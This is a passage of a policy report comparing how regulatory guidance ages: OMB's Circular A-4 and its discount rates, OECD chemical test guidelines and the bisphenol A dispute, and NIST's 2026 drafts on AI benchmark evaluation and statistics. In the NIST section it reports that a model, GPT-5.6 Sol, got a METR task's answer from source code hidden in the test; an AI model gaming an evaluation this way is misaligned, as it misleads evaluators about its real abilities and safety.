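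All of these researchers had some connection to the debate. Hahn and Dudley worked at a joint centre of two think tanks, the American Enterprise Institute and the Brookings Institution. Fraas and Lutter had worked at OMB, and the academic journal *Annual Review of Resource Economics* commissioned their paper. Ellig's report card was a project of the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, whose scholars had been criticising agencies' analyses since 1997. Neither Ellig nor Hahn and Dudley thank an outside funder in their acknowledgements.

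| | Hahn and Dudley | Fraas and Lutter | Ellig |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | 74 EPA analyses, 1982–99 | 13 analyses of large EPA rules, 2005–09 | 130 analyses of costly proposed rules, 2008–13 |
| Method | Yes-or-no questions about whether information was present | Checks against new and older requirements | Two trained readers gave 0 to 5 points on each of four criteria |
| Main result | 69% did not calculate net benefits | Scores from 3 to 9, with an average of 5.25 | Average of 10.7 out of 20 |
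| Change over time | No clear trend | Early progress on the harder requirements faded | A dip in 2010, but no lasting rise |

Hahn and Dudley found that the share of analyses that calculated net benefits rose from 26% under President Reagan to 39% under President Clinton, while the share that considered at least one alternative fell from 85% to 74%. Every analysis put a monetary value on some costs, but only about half did so for any benefits.

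Their scorecard measured whether information was present, not whether it was correct. EPA's analysis of its ozone standard scored very well, but other economists criticised it for leaving out the benefit of ozone blocking some ultraviolet radiation.

Once Circular A-4 was in force, agencies tended to follow the parts that took little work. Eleven of the 13 analyses that Fraas and Lutter examined used both of the required discount rates, which an agency can add late in OMB's review. Only two showed benefits and costs year by year. Analyses that did not quantify uncertainty were as common as those that did so fully. EPA's air pollution office began to address uncertainty soon after 2003, but the effort later lost momentum. The two best analyses concerned drinking water, where Congress had separately required EPA to study risks and costs.

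Ellig's readers found the largest gap at the first step. In 62 of the 130 analyses, the agency gave no significant evidence of the existence, size or cause of the problem it wanted to solve. Only one analysis scored as high as 18 out of 20.

Regulatory analyses scored better when auditors used a simpler test. For *Federal Rulemaking* (2014), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, checked 203 rules for key elements such as a statement of purpose. According to Ellig, GAO found some statement of need in every regulatory impact analysis, whereas his own readers thought only 42% explained the problem reasonably thoroughly. A regulator who checked only whether AI companies' test reports had the right headings could be misled in the same way.

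Good analysis would not necessarily have changed the rules. In 77 of Ellig's 130 cases, the agency did not explain how the analysis had affected any decision. GAO examined seven EPA analyses and found that EPA generally "did not use them as the primary basis" for its final decisions, according to Government Executive's *EPA Partially Adopts OMB's Guidance on Cost of Regulations* (2014). Hahn and Tetlock, in *Has Economic Analysis Improved Regulatory Decisions?*, call the link between analysis and policy "tenuous".

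The law explains some of this. The Clean Air Act forbids EPA to consider compliance costs when it sets national air quality standards. An agency that says it relied on an analysis also makes it easier for opponents to challenge that analysis in court, so some agencies may have used their analyses more than they admitted.

These studies do not establish whether Circular A-4 raised quality, because none applied the same scorecard to similar rules before and after 2003. But they make a large, steady improvement unlikely. *A New Measure of the Quality of Regulatory Analysis*, in The Regulatory Review, reported that no year's average in the report card's first four years differed significantly from the overall average. Ellig's fuller analysis found that scores dipped in 2010, about when the Obama administration would have begun proposing its own rules, and then recovered.

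OIRA's political weight seems to have made some difference to the quality of analyses. They averaged 10.9 points out of 20 under a head appointed by the president and 9.5 under an acting head. The gap remained after Ellig controlled for factors such as the size of the rule and the agency that wrote it. The difference is small and only a correlation, but it fits the British experience with major projects, where plans for policy evaluation improved after central government officials began asking for them.

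### Two discount rates for twenty years

OMB's default discount rate was 10% until 1992, when OMB lowered it to 7%, according to *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship* (Cordes, 2026). In 2003 OMB told agencies to show results at both 7% and 3%.

The two rates match the approaches that the UK Treasury used before and after 2003. The 7% rate is roughly the pre-tax return on private investment, which society loses if a rule forces companies to invest less. The 3% rate reflects how people weigh consumption now against benefits later, which OMB measured by the after-inflation return on long-term government debt.

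A rule that prevents a slow-developing cancer, for example, might bring its benefits only after 30 years.

| Discount rate | Value today of a $1 billion benefit in 30 years |
|---|---|
| 7% | $131 million |
| 3% | $412 million |
| 2% | $552 million |

If the rule that produced this benefit cost $500 million now, its cost would exceed the present value of the benefit at discount rates of 7% and 3%, but not at 2%. Fraas and Lutter thought EPA had probably welcomed the addition of the 3% rate in 2003, because a lower rate favours regulation.

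OMB then left both rates alone for twenty years, while the return on government debt fell.

### The revision of 2023

OMB published a draft revision in April 2023, under President Biden, saying it wanted the guidance to reflect "new developments in economic and other scientific understanding". The draft replaced the two discount rates with a single default of 1.7%. OMB raised this to 2.0% in the final version of November 2023, after public comments and a peer review, according to Xie's *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. The increase reduced the value today of the benefit in the table from $603 million to $552 million.

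OMB had a good argument for the lower rate. Bergeson and Hutton, describing the revision for a law firm, wrote that OMB took "an almost identical approach" to the one it used in 2003, with up-to-date numbers. OMB also planned to update the rate every three years, and it set lower rates for the distant future, falling to 1.1%.

Even some opponents accepted part of this. The American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, had concerns about the new rate but called updating a decades-old calculation "defensible" in its *Comments for the Record*. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, which campaigns against regulation, made a more basic objection. In its *Comments to the Office of Management and Budget on the proposed draft*, it argued that a discount rate is an ethical choice about how much the future matters, and that OMB's way of deriving one was arbitrary in 2003 and remained so in 2023.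 If that is right, newer data cannot settle what the rate should be, but the argument doesn't support the old rates either.

Dropping the 7% rate was harder to defend. Analysts can avoid needing a second rate by converting lost investment into the consumption it would have produced, then discounting everything at the lower rate. But in 2003 OMB required both rates because it thought the size of that conversion was too uncertain. *Ignored Peer Consensus on A-4* (Blomquist, 2024) reports that several of OMB's peer reviewers wanted to keep more than one rate. Joseph Aldy thought a lower rate "reasonable" but worried that a single one would hide uncertainty, and Cary Coglianese warned of a "false sense of precision".

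The revision also let agencies give more weight to a dollar that goes to a poor person than to one that goes to a rich person, much as Freeman and Groom later suggested for British projects. In a separate summary of the reviews, Blomquist concluded that most reviewers thought several of the controversial changes were "ill-advised". He was one of the reviewers and shared that view, so another reader might have counted the reviews differently.

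### The reversal of 2025

The new version had little time to affect anything. It applied to proposed rules from March 2024 and to most final rules from January 2025, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* (2023). In an executive order on deregulation signed on 31 January 2025, Trump told OMB to revoke the new version and reinstate the 2003 one, including its 3% and 7% discount rates.

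The order's stated aim was to reduce what Americans spend on complying with federal rules. It also required agencies to identify ten existing regulations for repeal whenever they proposed a new one. The president had been in office for eleven days when he signed it, which left no time for the public comments and peer review that had preceded the 2023 version.

OMB still updates discount rates for other purposes. In March 2026 it issued new rates for decisions such as whether an agency should lease or buy a building. These rates follow the interest rates assumed in the federal budget and "do not apply to regulatory analysis" (OMB, 2026). OMB therefore has the data and a routine for revising discount rates, but does not use that routine for the rates that affect regulation. Cordes, one of the peer reviewers in 2023, was still arguing in February 2026 that Circular A-4 needed revision.

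### Fossilisation, capture or democratic choice

By 2023, the 3% discount rate was out of date. OMB had based it on the return on government debt, and the same approach gave about 2% with newer figures. The White House Council of Economic Advisers had argued for a lower rate in January 2017, but 3% stayed in force for almost seven more years. The 7% rate is less clearly out of date, because the return on private investment need not fall when government borrowing rates do.

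The new discount rate in the 2023 revision looks like a correction. It suited an administration that wanted more regulation of pollution, but OMB stayed close to its old method and, after consultation, moved the rate in the direction its critics preferred. Its decision to keep a single rate, against the advice of several reviewers, had weaker support. That choice may have reflected the administration's preferences more than the evidence, but this is not enough to show capture by an outside interest.

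The reversal is harder to classify because it combined a political decision with a technical one. Trump had campaigned on cutting regulation, and he had the authority to withdraw White House guidance. An elected government may also decide how much weight to give poor people or future generations, since data cannot settle that. But the return on government debt is a fact that an election does not change. A president who wants fewer rules can say so openly in a decision rule, as Trump did with the requirement to find ten regulations to repeal. Bringing back an outdated 3% rate puts the same preference into the measurement, where readers of an analysis are less likely to notice it.

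Companies that face expensive rules benefit from higher discount rates, but this does not prove that they caused the change, so the case for capture is incomplete. The result is closer to deliberate fossilisation, because OMB had already updated the rate and the president's order reversed the update.

The order also ended the plan to update the rate every three years, because OMB had put that timetable in the circular itself. Congress could better protect a future timetable by writing it into law, as it did with the analysis of drinking water rules.

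## The OECD Test Guidelines: guidance on safety tests run by manufacturers

The manuals described so far tell officials how to do their own analysis. In chemical safety, governments rely on tests that manufacturers run themselves or pay laboratories to run. Companies that evaluate their own AI models are in a similar position, since they are looking for dangers they would rather not find. Governments agreed to share methods for chemical tests in 1981, so there has been time to see what common methods achieve and how they age.

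The agreement was made through the OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly rich countries. It has three parts:

- Test Guidelines describe individual tests, such as whether a chemical harms fertility in rats, in enough detail for laboratories anywhere to run them in the same way.
- Good Laboratory Practice (GLP) covers how a laboratory works, including how staff calibrate equipment, look after animals and store records.
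- Mutual Acceptance of Data obliges each country to accept a safety study from another country if the study followed the Test Guidelines and GLP.

According to APEC's *OECD Mutual Acceptance of Data for Chemicals*, seven countries outside the OECD, including India, Brazil and South Africa, had fully joined the data agreement by 2020. Each regulator still has to decide whether a study answers its question about a particular chemical, and two regulators can draw different conclusions from the same study.

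### The fraud behind Good Laboratory Practice

Good Laboratory Practice (GLP) began as a response to fraud. In the 1970s Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories (IBT) was the largest private testing laboratory in the United States. It carried out about 22,000 toxicology studies, 35% to 40% of all tests done in the country's private laboratories, according to Rosner and Markowitz's *“Ashamed” to Put His Name to It*. Some of its data were false. According to *Why Public Health Agencies Cannot Depend on Good Laboratory Practices* (Myers, vom Saal and colleagues, 2008), EPA told 235 chemical companies to re-examine more than 4,000 IBT tests, and the scandal cast doubt on 15% of the pesticides approved for use in the country.

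The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued the first GLP rules in 1978. In October 1983 a court convicted three former IBT officials of mail fraud and of lying to the government. EPA announced its own rules later that year, noting that many pesticides had needed lengthy retesting.

GLP and the Test Guidelines control different things. Suppose a laboratory weighs the organs of rats that have eaten a chemical. GLP requires staff to follow a written procedure and keep the original measurements, so that an inspector can reconstruct the study years later. The Test Guideline specifies which organs to weigh and how many rats to use. A laboratory could therefore comply fully with GLP while measuring something that would never reveal the chemical's harm.

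### What countries saved

In OECD's *Saving Costs in Chemicals Management* (2019), the estimated net saving from the organisation's chemical safety work is about €309.5 million a year, for a programme that costs €8.4 million. About two-thirds of the saving comes from new pesticides. The calculation is

saving = N × C × (M − 1) × s

where N is the number of new pesticides a year, C is the cost of testing each one, M is the number of regions in which companies sell it, and s is the share of tests that each further region would reject if countries had different methods. The OECD's figures are 11 pesticides, €21.5 million each, 3.5 regions and 35%, which give €207 million.

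The 35% is the least certain figure. The OECD took it from a survey of manufacturers and considers it conservative, because countries would probably reject more of the data that came from unfamiliar methods. But nobody can observe what would have happened without the agreement, and halving the percentage would halve the estimated saving.

The estimate for animals covers only new industrial chemicals. The OECD calculates that its work reduces the number of animals used each year from about 58,000 to 25,000. It credits 22,801 of the 32,702 spared to Mutual Acceptance of Data, and the rest to methods that predict a chemical's effects from its structure or from similar chemicals.

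### How a guideline changes

A scientist with a better test cannot simply submit it to the OECD. Pohl, Morel and colleagues (2025), in *Setting off on the right path*, and *Chemical carcinogen safety testing*, a paper from an OECD expert group, describe a process with five main steps:

1. A member country's national coordinator, the official who represents it in the programme, proposes a project.
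2. After two rounds of consultation, the coordinators of all the member countries have to accept it unanimously.
3. Experts nominated by governments develop the method. Industry and animal-protection groups can also send experts.
4. Laboratories validate the method. One laboratory repeats the test to see whether its results are stable, and several independent laboratories then check whether they get the same results.
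5. The experts draft the guideline, countries comment on it and the coordinators approve it.

Pohl and colleagues put the average time to develop a guideline at two to five years. The process often takes more than ten years from when someone identifies the need for a test, according to *Scientific concepts and methods for moving persistence assessments into the 21st century*. The science in a new guideline may therefore already be a decade old.

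Some of the delay comes from checks that make the guideline trustworthy, such as confirming that the test works outside its inventor's laboratory. Shortages of money and willing scientists add to the delay. OECD's *Resources for the validation of testing methods for chemicals* puts the laboratory costs of validating one method at €200,000 to €500,000, excluding staff. Academics gain little from repeating an experiment, because journals prefer new results. If public money is scarce, companies that can pay for validation will have more influence over which tests become official.

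The need for worldwide agreement also affects what kind of test can succeed. Pohl and colleagues advise scientists to "abandon the idea of producing the best possible method" and to aim for the minimum that regulators need. Laboratories in many countries must be able to afford the equipment and follow the procedure. This makes sense for a routine test, but it means a guideline will usually be less sensitive than the best research method of its day.

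The OECD revises its guidelines regularly. The coordinators meet every year, and in June 2025 the OECD announced 56 updates (Slankster-Schmierer, 2025, *OECD Releases 2025 Test Guideline Programme Updates*). This is close to living guidance, with an owner and a procedure, but some parts still become outdated. The OECD's guide to validation dates from 2005. The coordinators had already agreed to update it when Kovatch (2024) described the work to American advisers in *Updates to OECD Guidance Document 34*. A year later, new criteria for judging whether a method is ready were still in draft (Harrill, 2025).

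### The charge against guideline studies

Bisphenol A (BPA) is used in polycarbonate plastic and the linings of food cans. It can imitate the hormone oestrogen, and 93% of Americans aged six and over have detectable amounts in their urine, according to *Advancing human health risk assessment*. In 2008 the FDA and the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) both considered it safe at the levels in people's diets.

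Myers and 35 other scientists accused the two agencies of relying on a few industry-funded studies because they complied with GLP. Hundreds of government-funded studies had reported harm at low doses, but most did not follow GLP, and the agencies gave them much less weight. One of the scientists was Frederick vom Saal, whose laboratory had produced some of the disputed findings.

Their main scientific objection was that the industry studies could not have detected the harm. Experimenters often include a positive control, a substance known to cause the effect they are looking for. If it has no effect, the experiment has failed. In two of the older industry studies, the positive control had no effect. In a newer one, led by Rochelle Tyl, the mice showed the expected changes after a high dose of oestrogen. Myers and colleagues argued that animals so insensitive to oestrogen would not respond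 to small amounts of a much weaker imitation.

They also considered the measurements old-fashioned. Tyl's team weighed organs and examined tissue using methods established by the 1950s. Academic laboratories had used newer stains and genetic tests to find early signs of cancer in breast and prostate tissue, and had also studied behaviour, which Tyl's team did not test.

### The reply

Tyl (2009) answered in *Basic Exploratory Research versus Guideline-Compliant Studies* that the academic studies were often too small and hard to repeat. Her mouse study had 28 males and 28 females in each group. Vom Saal's laboratory had reported enlarged prostates from groups of six or seven males, and two larger studies had failed to reproduce the result. These were the two studies in which the positive control had no effect. Myers and colleagues considered them failed experiments, while Tyl doubted that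 the control substance worked at the low dose vom Saal had recommended.

Tyl's strongest argument was that many academics had injected BPA into animals or implanted it under their skin, whereas people mostly swallow it. The gut and liver inactivate more than 95% of a swallowed dose before it reaches the bloodstream. This weakens the studies that used injections, but not those in which animals swallowed BPA.

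She replied to the objection that the mice were insensitive by saying that earlier experiments had detected some effects at a tenth of the oestrogen dose used as the positive control. That is evidence that the mice could respond to less oestrogen, but it does not establish that they would respond to BPA at the disputed doses.

Her answer about prostates was weaker. Myers and colleagues noticed that the prostates of her untreated mice weighed more than 70 milligrams, compared with about 40 in other laboratories, and suspected that her staff had weighed surrounding tissue too. Tyl said that her mice were older, at 16 to 19 weeks, and that prostates grow with age. But the published weights she listed for the same strain included about 46 milligrams at 16 to 17 weeks and 58 at 23 weeks, so age explains only part of the difference. She also reported that the tissue slides showed no sign of extra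 tissue.

Industry groups defended the extra weight given to GLP studies. Becker, Janus and colleagues (2009), who worked for five American trade associations, pointed out in *Good Laboratory Practices and Safety Assessments* that regulators can inspect all the raw data from a GLP study but rarely see the data behind a journal article. But they agreed that GLP should not be the sole criterion, and Myers and colleagues did not want to abolish GLP for industry studies. The two sides still disagreed about how much a well-documented study should count if it may have measured the wrong things.

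### The CLARITY-BPA experiment

In 2010, three US government bodies, the FDA, the National Toxicology Program and the National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences, developed a joint programme called CLARITY-BPA to try to settle the argument. An FDA laboratory ran the two-year core study, which followed the guidelines. The laboratory also supplied animals and tissue to 14 academic laboratories, which looked for effects on the brain, heart, breast, prostate and other organs.

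The academics used rats raised in the same conditions and given the same doses as those in the core study, and did not know which rats had received BPA. This made several of the usual explanations for conflicting results less likely, including differences in diet or breed and an experimenter's expectations. If the core study found nothing and an academic laboratory found harm, the reason was more likely to be what each had measured or how it had analysed the data.

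The results, published from 2018 onwards, did not produce agreement. According to *A comprehensive review on the carcinogenic potential of bisphenol A*, the core study found possible harm only at the highest dose, 25,000 micrograms per kilogram of body weight a day, while one academic team concluded that BPA could raise the risk of prostate cancer in later life. *European Medicines Agency Conflicts With the European Food Safety Authority*, a critique of regulators who defend BPA, points to effects at the lowest dose in several organs, including some effects found in the core study.

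The two sides disagreed over whether such effects were real. Harm usually increases with the dose, so toxicologists who see an effect at a low dose but not at a higher one may attribute it to chance. Endocrinologists reply that hormones can work differently at low and high doses. Better-controlled animal tests could not resolve this disagreement, because it was about how to interpret the results.

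### The European cut

In 2023 EFSA cut its tolerable daily intake for BPA 20,000-fold, from 4 micrograms per kilogram of body weight to 0.2 nanograms. The tolerable daily intake is the amount a person can consume every day for life without appreciable risk. EFSA considered the CLARITY results in its new assessment, *Re‐evaluation of the risks to public health*, but based the limit on an increase in Th17 cells, a type of immune cell, in mice.

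Other regulators did not follow Europe in lowering the limit. According to *Determining a NOAEL for the consortium linking academic and regulatory insights* (2025), agencies in North America, Australia and Asia have concluded that dietary exposure is below 0.5 micrograms per kilogram of body weight a day and poses no significant risk. An intake of 0.5 micrograms per kilogram would be an eighth of the old European limit and 2,500 times the new one.

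The European Medicines Agency also objected, arguing that BPA had not affected Th17 cells in CLARITY. Its critics replied that nobody in the programme had measured them. A CLARITY study of the immune system had found no significant change in the mix of immune cells, which is relevant but does not establish whether BPA affected Th17 cells in particular.

An increase in Th17 cells is an early change that may or may not lead to disease. Tyl had wanted researchers to validate new measurements and link them to harm before regulators relied on them. That would prevent false alarms about useful chemicals, but it could expose people to harmful ones for years while the research continued. The Test Guidelines can make the measurement more reliable, but someone still has to judge which of these mistakes is worse.

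### Fraud, comparability and excluded evidence

GLP probably reduced the kind of fraud that IBT committed, though the evidence is indirect. Inventing results is harder when inspectors can compare a report with the original records. But under GLP the manufacturer still pays for the study and can influence its design without anyone falsifying data. *Good Laboratory Practices Are Not Synonymous with Good Scientific Practices* (vom Saal and Myers, 2010) noted that more than 200 government-funded studies had found low-dose effects of BPA, while no industry-funded study had. Sponsors' influence could explain that pattern, but so could differences in methods, or the reluctance of academics and journals to publish studies that find no effect.

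The gain in comparability is clearer. Because laboratories follow the same methods, countries can use one another's studies and companies avoid repeating tests. The disadvantage is that if a guideline's method misses an effect, every country that accepts the study will miss it too, unless somebody looks at other evidence.

Mutual Acceptance of Data requires governments to accept conforming studies but does not forbid them to use others. Regulators themselves chose to filter studies by conformity. EFSA and the FDA said they would consider all the data on BPA, but their criteria left nearly 1,000 studies unused, according to *Biomonitoring Studies Should Be Used by Regulatory Agencies*. The filter was convenient because conforming studies are easier to compare and come with full records. It also suited manufacturers, who pay for most of those studies. In 1997, three scientists at the chemical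 company BASF proposed a scoring system for regulators that gives its top mark to studies that follow or closely match an accepted guideline, preferably under GLP.

Slow revision made the filter more harmful. In 1996 the US Congress ordered EPA to introduce new tests for chemicals that interfere with hormones. The tests were due by 2000, but according to Myers and colleagues, EPA was more than eight years behind schedule in 2008. Academic methods could not pass the filter until they were validated, and the official validation programme was late. This looks like fossilisation, at least for hormone effects, because the older tests remained the standard after Congress had recognised the gap. The delay is not enough to show capture, since manufacturers may have benefited from it without causing it.

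EFSA's 2023 decision suggests that the system could always have worked without the filter. EFSA gave decisive weight to a measurement from outside the standard guideline studies, and the countries that share data did not have to change their agreement to allow this.

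## NIST's drafts on evaluating AI models

In 2026, the AI testing centre at NIST, the US standards institute, worked on three documents about evaluating AI models: a draft in January, a finished report in February and another draft in November. This was faster than the OECD's process for chemical tests, where an idea can take ten years to become a guideline. Following the statistical advice in NIST's documents would stop evaluators from making many claims that their data can't support, but it wouldn't fix a test that measures the wrong ability. The centre also stopped publishing the results of its own tests that year.

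### Practices for automated benchmarks

The January draft, NIST AI 800-2, covers only automated benchmarks. NIST considers these especially useful for organisations that are short of time, expertise or money. The guidance is voluntary and is meant mainly for technical staff at AI companies, at organisations that deploy AI and at outside testers.

Suppose a company wants to know how well its model finds security flaws in software. NIST's three stages would take the company's evaluators through these steps:

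1. They define the objective and choose benchmarks. They write down which ability they want to measure and how the company will use the result, then record whether each benchmark tests that ability directly or only something related to it. They also ask whether the model could have seen the questions during training.
2. They set up and run the test. They decide how to word the prompts, how many attempts the model gets at each task, how much reasoning it may do and whether it can use the internet. They then track the results and look for bugs.
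3. They analyse and report the results. They give a standard error or confidence interval with each score, share details of the test, and avoid claims that go beyond what the benchmark covers.

Smith (2026) reported in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* that NIST considers the choice of whether to allow internet access particularly consequential, because a model might look up the answers. But blocking access in a safety test can make a model look less dangerous than it is, since a real attacker would be online. Blocking access also does not prevent every kind of cheating. In one of METR's tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol got its answer from source code hidden in the test.

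The aims of test design can also conflict. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), NIST names four: comparability, external validity, cost control and getting the best performance out of the model. An evaluator who gives every model the same prompts and tools can compare them fairly, but may underestimate a model that needs a different set-up. A buyer may prefer the fair comparison, but a safety evaluator usually needs to know the most a model can do, and should accept less comparable results to find out.

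NIST also distinguishes established practices from "emerging" ones, such as publishing transcripts of what a model did during a test, and asks the public which practices belong in each group. These labels would be useful in a regularly revised guide, because the emerging practices are the most likely to need correction.

The draft mainly covers tests of what models can do, although NIST thinks many of the practices also suit tests of other properties, such as robustness. NIST considers automated benchmarks a poor fit for tasks that are subjective, keep changing or involve people. They would therefore be a poor fit for much of what safety evaluators want to know, including whether a model helps a novice build a weapon.

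Comments on the draft closed on 31 March 2026. NIST does not appear to have published a final version by early December, so anyone who uses the document is working from a ten-month-old draft. NIST intends to update its guidelines as the field advances but has not given a date.

### Two kinds of accuracy

The February report, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026), deals with a narrower problem. Evaluators often publish a single accuracy figure without explaining what it is supposed to estimate. The report distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is how well a model does on the particular questions in the benchmark, from generalised accuracy, which is how well it would do on all similar questions.

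The two have different margins of error. A model may answer the same question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next, which makes both figures uncertain. Generalised accuracy has a second source of uncertainty, because a different sample of questions might have been easier or harder. If a model answers n questions k times each, the standard errors are

benchmark accuracy: SE = √(W / nk)

generalised accuracy: SE = √(B / n + W / nk)

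where W measures how inconsistent the model is on the same question and B measures how much its chance of success varies between questions. With one run per question, W and B add up to p(1 − p), where p is the average accuracy.

For example, suppose a model scores 60% on 200 questions, with W at 0.08 and B at 0.16.

| | Standard error, one run per question | Standard error, ten runs per question |
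|---|---|---|
| Benchmark accuracy | 2.0 points | 0.6 points |
| Generalised accuracy | 3.5 points | 2.9 points |

Extra runs make the model's score on these 200 questions very precise, but they remove little of the uncertainty about its score on other questions. Even after a thousand runs, the second standard error would not fall below 2.8 points unless the evaluator added more questions.

The usual formula, which divides the standard deviation of the results by the square root of the number of questions, gives 3.5 points here. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, explains that this formula is correct for generalised accuracy but overstates the uncertainty in benchmark accuracy. The opposite mistake, calculating a margin of error for the fixed benchmark and then making a claim about a model's general ability, is more dangerous because the claim will sound more certain than the data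 allow.

Keller and colleagues also tried a method called a generalised linear mixed model, which is common in other fields but rare in AI testing. In a simple version, the chance p that a model answers a question correctly is given by

log(p / (1 − p)) = a − d

where a is the model's ability and d is the question's difficulty. The method treats the difficulties as random draws from a bell curve. Evaluators estimate the abilities and the curve from the results, then average over the curve to get generalised accuracy.

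They applied the method to 22 leading models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (hard science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (questions in several languages). It gave similar estimates of generalised accuracy to a simple average, with narrower confidence intervals. These intervals depend on extra assumptions and may be too narrow if the real difficulties don't follow the assumed curve. Evaluators can check some of these assumptions against the data.

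Some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. In these pairs, one model was better on the benchmark's own questions, but the evidence did not establish that it was better at questions of that kind. A company could truthfully report the difference in benchmark accuracy and leave readers to infer that its model was better at such questions in general.

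The method can also reveal problems with a benchmark. The people who wrote the GPQA-Diamond questions labelled them by difficulty, but the labels had little to do with how hard the questions were for the 22 models. Evaluators should therefore be careful about using human ratings of a task's difficulty to judge how advanced a model is. METR's time horizon has a firmer basis, because METR timed people doing most of its tasks, but it also measures models on a scale of human difficulty.

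None of this establishes that the questions measure the right thing. Generalised accuracy extends a result to similar questions, but not to the harm that a safety evaluator is worried about. A score can be irrelevant to that harm even if its confidence interval is calculated correctly.

### How many questions a comparison needs

A comparison of two models needs far more questions than many people would expect. Suppose each model answers its own random set of 200 questions from the same large pool. One scores 62% and the other 58%. The standard error of the difference is

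SE = √(0.62 × 0.38 / 200 + 0.58 × 0.42 / 200) ≈ 0.049

or 4.9 percentage points, which is larger than the gap itself. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 6 points in favour of the second model to 14 points in favour of the first. The result is therefore weak evidence that the first model is better.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 4 points at the usual 5% significance level, each model would have to answer

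n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.62 × 0.38 + 0.58 × 0.42) / 0.04² ≈ 2,350 questions

Companies often want to know whether a new model is more dangerous than the last one. If the new model is 4 points better at a dangerous skill, a test with only 200 questions per model has about a 13% chance of detecting the difference. The rest of the time, it would find "no significant increase."

Giving both models the same questions helps a lot. If the models have separate sets, one may score higher because it got easier questions. With a shared set that can't happen, and the comparison depends only on the questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. The standard error becomes

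SE = √((s − g²) / n)

where s is the share of questions on which exactly one model is right and g is the gap between their scores. The more the two models succeed and fail on the same questions, the smaller s is.

| Questions that exactly one model gets right | Standard error with 200 questions | Questions needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 48% (no more agreement than chance) | 4.9 points | 2,350 |
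| 40% | 4.5 points | 1,950 |
| 16% | 2.8 points | 780 |
| 8% | 2.0 points | 385 |

In the third row, for example, the first model is right and the second wrong on 10% of the questions, and the reverse is true on 6%. Testing both models on the same questions cuts the number of questions required by two-thirds. But 200 questions would still be too few to establish a 4-point gap, and evaluators can't know in advance how often the models will agree.

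Most evaluators already give competing models the same benchmark, so to get the gain they only need to change the calculation and keep the result for every question. NIST suggests in the January draft that evaluators consider publishing these results along with the totals, which would let outsiders do the calculation too.

### What the public asked NIST to change

NIST said it did not plan to publish the comments on its January draft, although the law might require it to disclose them. Outsiders therefore know only about comments that their writers posted. The known comments are from academics and campaigning organisations, who mostly ask for a wider scope.

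The Princeton University researchers wanted NIST to cover reliability as well as accuracy. They had tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs and scored them on twelve measures, which they grouped under four headings:

- Consistency is whether an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task.
- Robustness is whether it copes with small changes, such as a reworded instruction.
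- Predictability is whether it can tell when it is likely to fail.
- Safety is how much harm its failures do.

Accuracy rose steadily among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, but reliability barely improved. Companies have since replaced those models, and the researchers called their findings preliminary. But the argument for measuring reliability doesn't depend on this trend.

Suppose two agents each complete 70% of a set of 100 tasks. The first always completes the same 70 and fails the rest, while the second has a 70% chance of completing any task on each attempt. If a business needs a task done correctly five times in a row, the first agent will succeed on 70% of the tasks and the second on 17%. The business could also learn which tasks not to give the first agent.

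An inconsistent model is worse for a business but more useful to an attacker who can keep trying and needs only one success. After five attempts at each task, the first agent has still completed only 70% of them, while the second has completed more than 99%. NIST recognises in its draft that risk assessors may care about a model's best or worst behaviour, but it treats the number of attempts mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The Princeton researchers wanted NIST to require repeated runs. They seem to be right, at least for safety tests, because one run per task can't distinguish the two agents.

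They also wanted NIST to treat publishing transcripts as essential for safety tests. Transcripts from a simulated customer service job had shown that wrong charges and refunds were the most common rule violation, which the final scores could not have shown. Some of the benchmark's own answers were also wrong, so agents that were correctly confident looked overconfident.

The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA), an American civil rights group, commented on the draft on behalf of itself and 17 other organisations. It had used the draft to test whether language models that recommend homes steered buyers towards different areas by race. NFHA's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) argues that the most important decisions come in the first stage, when evaluators choose what to measure, because an evaluator could follow every later practice and never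 test for discrimination.

The groups asked NIST to add tests for discrimination to the objectives for areas such as housing, lending and employment, and to support new benchmarks for them. They also wanted evaluators to combine automated benchmarks with human review, red-teaming and tests in real use. Their own trial supported that request, because people who checked the raw data found invented information and faulty prompts that the automatic scoring had missed. The groups also warned that an evaluation can break if a company withdraws the model that does the grading.

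Some of their requests went beyond guidance on method. They wanted NIST to make certain tests mandatory and to recommend what to do when a system turned out to be harmful. NIST can't impose requirements through a voluntary document, and advice on acting on results would start to turn the guide into a decision rule. But their main point is about construct validity. If the objective leaves out a harm, evaluators will not find it, however carefully they work later, and this applies equally to dangerous capabilities.

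The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) said that insurers, regulators and certification bodies increasingly rely on evaluation results, and that many of the people who use these results have no technical training. The organisation asked NIST to address those uses and to treat how safely a model behaves as a separate subject of testing.

AI companies have a large stake in how others test their products, and NIST based the draft partly on its centre's work with leading American AI organisations, so some of them probably commented too. Any requests they made are not public. When NIST publishes a final version, readers will see what changed, but not whether a company asked for the changes. NIST could fix this by releasing the comments, as it said it might do for NIST (2026), a later draft on AI evaluation that was open for comment from August to October.

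### Uplift studies

NIST said in January that it expected to write guidelines on other kinds of evaluation. The centre's next draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (NIST SP 2400-801), is about uplift studies. It came out on 24 November 2026 and is open for comment until 22 February 2027. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI.

These studies provide information that benchmarks don't. *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (2026), a paper by researchers from RAND and several universities, notes that most existing methods compare AI systems with one another and often reveal little about their effects on people. A model might correctly answer every factual question about growing a virus and still be of little use to a novice who doesn't know what to ask. It might also help more than its test scores suggest, by spotting the novice's mistakes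 and keeping them from giving up.

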